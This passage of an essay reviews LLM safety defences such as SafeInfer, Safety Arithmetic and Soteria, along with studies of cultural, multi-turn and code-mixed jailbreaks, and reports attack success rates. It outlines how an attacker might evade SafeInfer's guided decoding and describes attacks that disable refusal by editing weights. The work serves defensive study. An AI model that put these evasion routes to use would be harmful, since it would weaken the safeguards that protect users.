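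The researchers also tried five well-known jailbreak methods on Llama-2, including GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for text that breaks its refusals. On AdvBench, the five methods succeeded 29% to 52% of the time against Llama-2 alone and 0% to 7% of the time against SafeInfer. But the paper describes no attack designed to beat SafeInfer, and the formula suggests how one might work. Guided decoding suppresses only words to which the harmful copy gives a higher probability than the target does. If an attacker found a wording that made the target give harmful words at least as high a probability as the harmful copy does, guided decoding would not suppress them.

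SafeInfer also takes much more computation, because a second model of the same size has to process every token. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, adding a second model raised the time per token from 25 to 49 milliseconds. Speculative sampling, which drafts several tokens with little computation and then checks them together, reduced this to about 30. Banerjee and colleagues' preprint has a section acknowledging that SafeInfer is slow, tedious to tune and dependent on good demonstrations, but the published version omits it.

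The operator also has to build and store a model that answers harmful questions. The defence works only if someone chooses to run it, so a person who downloads the weights can leave it out.

### Safety Arithmetic, a related method without Mukherjee

*Safety Arithmetic* (2024), by Rima Hazra, Sayan Layek, Somnath Banerjee and Soujanya Poria, avoids the second model by changing the weights in advance.

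They too begin by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful answers. They subtract the original weights from the copy's to get a "harm vector" of the changes made by the harmful training. They keep only the largest 10% of these changes, multiply them by two or three, and subtract them from the weights of the model they want to protect.

The trimming is essential. Subtracting the whole harm vector slightly raised Llama-2's attack success rate on AdvBench, from 19.8% to 21.7%, while subtracting the trimmed vector lowered it to 12.9%.

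In the next step, steering, the researchers take about 30 harmful questions, pair each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and find the main direction in which the hidden states for the two kinds of answer differ. While the model is answering, they add a small amount of this direction to the hidden state at every layer and token. They then rescale each hidden state to its original length to protect the model's other abilities.

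With both steps, the ASR on AdvBench fell to 6.2% for Llama-2 and from 61.0% to 24.2% for Mistral. For WizardMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, it fell from 79.6% to 37.7%. Llama-2 also refused fewer harmless XSTest questions, 8.7% instead of 17.8%. If this result holds up, the balance is better than SafeInfer's, because the model became both safer and less prone to over-refusal. As in the SafeInfer study, one dataset was used for two purposes. NicheHazardQA supplied the harmful training data and was also a test set.

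The study partly fills a gap in research on model editing by testing what happens after a harmless edit. Hazra and colleagues collected about 40 harmless questions and answers on sensitive topics, such as the long-term effects of bullying, and edited Llama-2 with them. The model's attack success rate on NicheHazardQA rose from 31.6% to 38.4%, compared with 46.9% after edits with unethical answers. Changing the weights at all may therefore account for nearly half of the increase seen after unethical edits. But the researchers picked these examples to show that harmless edits can make a model less safe, so a typical factual update may well have a smaller effect.

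They also tested an attack that disables refusal by altering the model's internals. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack raised the protected model's ASR from 8.2% to 19.5%. The unprotected model scored 26.4% under the same attack, so some protection survived. But the test favored the defender because the researchers applied the steering after the attack. Someone able to rewrite the weights could usually switch off the steering too. Banerjee's thesis adds examples of models using Safety Arithmetic that still produce harmful text in Bengali, Bulgarian and Hindi, to argue for Soteria, the group's later multilingual method.

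It is tempting to rank SafeInfer above Safety Arithmetic because its ASRs on Llama-2 are lower. The two papers' scores for their shared rivals are a reason not to. Both papers tested SafeDecoding and another defence, Self-CD, with Llama-2 on HEx-PHI:

| Defence on Llama-2, HEx-PHI | ASR in the SafeInfer paper | ASR in the Safety Arithmetic paper |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 6.4% | 19.8% |
| Self-CD | 4.2% | 22.8% |

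The instructions to the GPT-4 judge differed, and other details may have too. Whatever the cause, a three- to fivefold gap for the same defence is larger than most differences between rival methods.

### Newer defences

Mukherjee's later papers move away from fixed adjustments. *AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), on which Mukherjee is last author, describes earlier decoding methods, apparently including SafeInfer, as rigid and insensitive to context. It focuses on advice that is dangerous only in certain situations, such as telling someone who is driving to answer a text message right away.

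In AURA, the model drafts two step-by-step answers, criticises them, and then uses the criticism to write several new ones. A separate model scores every step for logic and safety, and AURA picks the answer with the highest average score. AURA cut the attack success rate by up to half on two sets of multi-turn jailbreaks. Writing and scoring several answers probably takes more compute than running SafeInfer's second model.

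Sometimes a refusal is the wrong answer, for instance when the user is in distress. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), which Mukherjee also co-authored, subtracts a trimmed harm vector, as Safety Arithmetic does. A second model then guides each next word towards sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgmental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness, and the user can set the weight of each. The guidance formula multiplies two models' probabilities, much as CounterGeDi did in 2022.

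Subtracting a harm vector makes harmful answers less likely, as the Safety Arithmetic results show, but doesn't rule them out. The researchers overstate the method's effect when they describe removing harm as a hard constraint that comes before everything else.

Outside the group, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CARE* that contrastive decoding, the family of methods that includes guided decoding, often sacrifices too much response quality for safety. In their system, a guard model checks the text as it is generated. When the guard detects something unsafe, the system deletes the most recent stretch, has the language model criticise what it wrote, and lets it try again. This design is appealing because it leaves an answer alone unless the guard flags it, whereas SafeInfer alters the probabilities at every word of every answer. Its success depends on how well the guard distinguishes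 harmful text from harmless text.

In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) make tiny changes to the numbers that represent the user's words, check how harmful the resulting answer is with OpenAI's moderation service, and repeat, usually about twice. This requires neither a harmful copy nor a safety vector. Across five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, it removed nearly every answer the service had flagged. But the same service both guided the changes and graded the results, so the improvement may partly come from answers that pass the service's check without being safer. The SafeInfer study at least used separate tools for the defence and the grading.

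## Does safety carry over to other languages and cultures?

The test questions for SafeInfer and Safety Arithmetic were in English. A model that refuses them may still comply with a harmful request that concerns a culture its developers gave little thought to, is written in Bengali, or mixes Hindi with English, as many Indians do when they type. Mukherjee's group has studied all three situations in papers he co-authored.

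### The same insult about eleven cultures

In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2024), Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, with Mukherjee as last author, built two sets of offensive questions about particular cultures. The paper appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The researchers used languages as a rough stand-in for cultures and chose eleven, from Arabic and Bengali to Spanish and American English (one figure caption says twelve). The questions are in English, so the study tests how models talk about a culture, not how they behave in its language.

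For the global set, the researchers took 15 to 18 questions on each topic from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as migration and religion. An unnamed model without safety training wrote 25 offensive questions from each survey question. GPT-4 and an automatic toxicity scorer picked out the harmful ones, and students then checked those, leaving about 625. Each has eleven versions that differ only in an opening such as "Specifically in Bengali culture". The local set has about 5,640 questions, generated from lists of subjects that are sensitive in a particular culture, such as dowry and caste in Hindi-speaking India.

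The main tests used 74 global questions and roughly 30 local ones per culture. The researchers asked each question on its own and also turned it into a conversation of five to eight turns that began innocently. These are the average attack success rates (ASRs) for five of the nine models:

| Model | Global, single question | Global, conversation | Local, single question | Local, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
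| Phi (4B) | 9.3% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 19.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.7% | 31.7% | 72.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 15.1% | 39.2% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 10.1% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 26.7% | 46.6% | 72.5% | 38.1% |

The global set allows the fairest comparison between cultures because only the culture's name changes. Averaged over all nine models, the single-question ASR is highest for Bengali culture (31%) and lowest for American culture (19%). The judge knew which culture was involved, so some of this gap could come from the judge rather than the models.

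Most models did much worse on the local questions. The researchers think this is because developers do not train models on the sensitivities of individual cultures, which is plausible, but the local questions also differ from the global ones in content. Vicuna seems to be an exception, with 34% on local questions and 51% on global ones, but the researchers probably tested it on different questions from the other models. Its local score for each culture is an exact fraction of 600, the size of a culture's full local set.

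Conversations raised the attack success rate (ASR) on global questions for eight of the nine models and lowered it on local questions for eight of the nine. The drop may have occurred only because the local conversations ended on milder questions. One example in the paper ends with the question of whether some Bengali communities use dowry for financial gain, which a sociologist might reasonably ask.

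The results don't match the paper's description of the global test questions as the ones to which most models gave harmful answers. If at least five of the nine models had failed on every question, the average single-question ASR would be at least 56%, but it is 27%. The selection may have relied on an earlier round of answers or a looser judge.

### Who decided what was harmful?

A model wrote the questions, and GPT-4 filtered them before seven undergraduates per culture voted on whether each one was harmful. The paper's description of the students doesn't include their cultural backgrounds, so it is unclear whether those who checked the Korean questions were Korean. The lists of sensitive subjects are based partly on web pages, which for Bengal include Wikipedia, a language-learning site and an article on misconceptions about Bengalis.

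GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, judged the answers, and four people with experience in AI safety settled the disagreements. The scores therefore reflect what these judges thought would offend Bengalis, which may differ from what Bengalis would find offensive.

To make models safer, the researchers also built a second dataset of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. In the abstract they credit "feedback from diverse annotators", but in the procedure they describe, Llama models wrote the preferred answers. The rejected answer was a harmful one from Mistral in some pairs, while in the rest both answers were safe and GPT-4 chose which one to prefer.

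They trained three models on these pairs in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to write the preferred answer and penalises it when the rejected one stays too likely. ORPO does not need the frozen copy.

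| Model and questions | ASR before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, global | 9.3% | 32.6% | 3.1% |
| Phi, local | 35.6% | 56.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral, global | 17.7% | 14.7% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, local | 72.0% | 38.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, global | 36.1% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, local | 35.0% | 14.1% | 2.2% |

The paper's headline result for Mistral, a fall from 71.96% to 3.07%, takes its starting rate from the local questions and its final rate from the global ones. On the local questions alone, the rate fell slightly further, to 2.35%. The headline result also does not show that DPO made Phi much less safe. The researchers credit ORPO's penalty for its better results, but they ran both methods with default settings, so tuning might have improved DPO's results.

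ORPO barely changed Mistral's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous (5.22% before, 5.24% after). But XSTest was not designed to test harmless questions about particular cultures. A model that had learned to refuse anything beginning "Specifically in Bengali culture" would score very well on the global set. The training data included about 6,700 harmless questions about cultures, which should discourage this kind of refusal, but the paper reports no refusal rate for such questions.

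### Two languages in one request

Code-mixing means using two or more languages in one sentence, as in "Mujhe kal tak yeh report submit karni hai" ("I have to submit this report by tomorrow"). In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions from the cultural study in code-mixed form. Mukherjee is again the last author. Each rewritten question was about 60% in one of ten languages and 40% in English, and it followed the grammar of the non-English language.

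| Model | Global, English | Global, code-mixed | Local, English | Local, code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (4B) | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |

These increases are large, but the English and code-mixed scores may not be comparable. The English scores for each culture are identical to those in the earlier paper, so the researchers apparently reused them. That paper combined two model judges with human experts, while GPT-4o alone judged the code-mixed answers.

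The change of judge probably does not explain the whole gap. When native speakers checked a sample, they disagreed with GPT-4o on 16.7% of the Hindi-English answers and 20% of the Bengali-English ones. Even if every disagreement were a false alarm, Phi's ASR for Bengali-English would still be about 45%, compared with 2.7% in English. But the study did not test questions written entirely in Bengali or Hindi, so it can't show whether mixing languages matters or whether moving away from English is enough to produce the effect.

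### Do harmful words lose their influence?

The researchers suspected that words signalling harm have less influence on a model's output when a sentence mixes languages. They estimated each word's influence using integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real words and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. In one example with Mistral, "destruction" scored 0.92 in the English question, while its Hindi counterpart "nuksan" scored 0.33 in the mixed one.

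To compare sentences of different lengths, they ranked the words by influence and measured the drop as

$$\Delta RI = \frac{1}{r_{English}} - \frac{1}{r_{mixed}}$$

where $r$ is a word's rank. A word that falls from first place to fourth loses 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. When the English answer was safe and the mixed one harmful, words such as "parasites" fell sharply. When both answers were safe, or both harmful, the ranks changed little. The paper presents these results as word clouds, without averages or a statistical test.

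Such scores show which words an output is sensitive to, but not that a lower score caused the harmful answer, because the two scores explain different outputs. A refusal may be very sensitive to "destruction", since the word is a reason to refuse, while a compliant answer may be less sensitive to it. The lower score could therefore be a result of the failure to refuse. Where both answers were harmful, the model complied even though the harmful words kept their high ranks.

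One of the group's own experiments also counts against the simple explanation. Banerjee and colleagues translated only the most toxic words of the English questions. If the model had missed the harm because it no longer recognised those words, the ASR should have been close to that of full code-mixing. With Mistral and Bengali, the ASR was 28% after translating one word and 18% after two, compared with 20% for plain English and 64% for full mixing. Translating words that were less toxic instead gave an average ASR of about 65% over the ten languages, compared with 72% for full mixing.

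The researchers conclude that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves. A better test of the cause would be to restore the lost influence inside the model and check whether the model starts refusing again.

### Whole requests in Indian languages

Independent evidence suggests that the language of a request alone can affect how safely a model responds. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers translate 500 English prompts into twelve South Asian languages and gave them to ten models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4. GPT-4o judged 18.7% of the 60,000 responses unsafe. This figure is not an attack success rate, because a quarter of the prompts are harmless. It also varied greatly between models, at 49.5% for Qwen1.5 and 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also produced IndicJR, which they list among toxicity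 benchmarks.

Safety varied with language, but less than their most striking figure suggests. A prompt got the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time, but this is a very strict measure. If each translation independently got the usual label 84% of the time, all twelve would agree in only about 12% of cases. The judge's errors also lower the figure, since its agreement with human annotators was only moderate to good (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

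### Soteria

Soteria is the group's attempt to close such gaps by changing a small part of the model for each language. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, with Mukherjee as the fourth of five authors, combined two ideas from the group's earlier defences:

1. They translated five simple tasks, such as naming opposites and capital cities, into each of twelve languages.
2. For each language, they ranked the attention heads by how much they helped the model do these tasks, with the method that Todd and colleagues used to find function vectors. They kept the top half.
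3. They computed a harm vector, as in Safety Arithmetic.
4. They set the harm vector to zero everywhere except in the weights that carry the chosen heads' output to the rest of the model, and subtracted what was left.

$$\hat{M} = M - \lambda \hat{H}_v$$

$M$ is the original model's weights, $\hat{H}_v$ is the reduced harm vector, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the change. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, the change alters 512 heads with about 524,000 weights each, or roughly 3% of the model.

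The main tests used MultiJail, a set of harmful requests compiled by other researchers, and the group's new XThreatBench, which has 250 prompts, based on Meta's content rules, in each of twelve languages. MultiJail lacks seven of those languages, so the group used Google Translate to add them. The group also left out answers that GPT-4o couldn't judge because its content filter blocked them, and these may have been some of the worst.

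For these two sets, the main version's results appear only as bar charts. The paper gives exact numbers for a variant, SoteriaU, which uses one list of heads that matter in most of the languages. This is how it changed the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Training data available | MultiJail | XThreatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 43% → 26% | 21% → 13% |
| French | High | 41% → 10% | 18% → 10% |
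| Hindi | Medium | 54% → 22% | 17% → 17% |
| Thai | Medium | 49% → 34% | 23% → 13% |
| Bengali | Low | 34% → 32% | 28% → 18% |
| Tamil | Low | 52% → 22% | 20% → 19% |

The gains are uneven. On XThreatBench, Phi 3.5 became less safe in five of the twelve languages, and its attack success rate in Thai rose from 5% to 16%.

In a talk, Mukherjee cited a fall from about 60% to 10%, but no table in the paper shows one that large. The biggest fall among the SoteriaU results is from 54% to 22%, for Llama 3.1 in Hindi on MultiJail. For languages with little training data, the paper's text describes much weaker results than the talk did, with starting rates on MultiJail often above 60% and final rates rarely below 40%. But in the paper's table of exact results, none of these languages starts above 52%.

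Soteria did better than three rival methods. On MultiJail in the high-resource languages, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of about 15% to 20% with Soteria, 25% to 30% with Safety Arithmetic and 30% to 35% with the other two. One of those two, TIES, also subtracts about 3% of the harm vector but picks the largest changes wherever they are, so Soteria's choice of heads seems to help. The paper does not report a test with randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear whether the ranking matters or any half of the heads would work as well.

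General ability barely changed. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 73 to 72.9, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, stayed at 44.14. The paper gives no results for over-refusal.

### Can one language be changed separately?

Soteria's premise is that each language depends on its own set of attention heads. But for each language, the method picks half of the heads based on how useful they are in that language, whether or not other languages also use them. Two halves picked at random would share about half their heads.

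On a third test set, XSafety, Llama 3.1's ASR averaged 11.8% over the twelve languages without a defence, 5.5% with a separate list for each language and 6.9% with the shared list. For Qwen 2, the shared list did slightly better than the separate ones. Most of Soteria's benefit therefore doesn't depend on treating languages separately.

Changing a model to make it safer may also affect how it handles language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, translated the group's TechHazardQA questions into seven languages and studied three models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. They looked for features that predict a harmful answer and features that identify the prompt's language. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the two kinds of feature pointed in partly similar directions (average similarities of 0.30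 and 0.34, where 1 means the same direction). The two kinds overlapped much less in Gemma 2.

They then switched off five harm features while the models answered in Hindi. All three models gave harmful answers less often, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma mostly kept to it. In another experiment, they replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones, and the share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points.

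Upadhyaya and Sikdar did not test Soteria's heads, so their finding does not refute the method. It does give a reason to check whether a Bengali speaker still gets an answer in Bengali, which Banerjee and colleagues do not report. The risk of an answer in the wrong language may be greatest for languages with little training data, because Soteria's highest-ranked heads for them were in Llama's last few layers, where Upadhyaya and Sikdar found the strongest overlap.

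By contrast, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for the part of the model where language matters least. In a middle layer, the same request in English, Swahili and Bengali produces similar activity. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from this activity, then trained the model to use the classifier's signal when answering. All the training data was in English, Chinese and Korean. Llama 3.1's average ASR over ten languages and two test sets fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. With Qwen2.5 7B, standard training on the same three languages left the ASR in Swahili between 44% and 57%, while LASA cut it to 13%.

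LASA provides stronger evidence than Soteria that safety can carry over to languages with little data, because LASA had no safety training in Swahili. The transfer still depends on how well the model understands the language. On a translated version of HarmBench, Llama with LASA gave harmful answers to 16% of requests in Swahili and 17% in Bengali.

The two papers also report different ASRs for unprotected Llama 3.1 on MultiJail. In English, the ASR is 13% in Yang and colleagues' paper and 43% in the Soteria paper, while the Bengali figures are close, at 39% and 34%. English is therefore much safer than Bengali in the first paper but less safe in the second. This difference may come from the judges, because Soteria's judge used the same broad question about ethical concerns as SafeInfer's.

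Safety training can also make answers less helpful. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found that this loss of helpfulness is usually greater outside English. They compared four large models with versions whose refusals they had disabled, using harmless questions that sound sensitive. In most of the five other languages tested, the judge preferred the version without refusals more often than in English. Refusals explained only part of the difference. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one often gave less detail. MMLU and TruthfulQA, the general-ability tests in the Soteria paper, do not measure this kind of loss.
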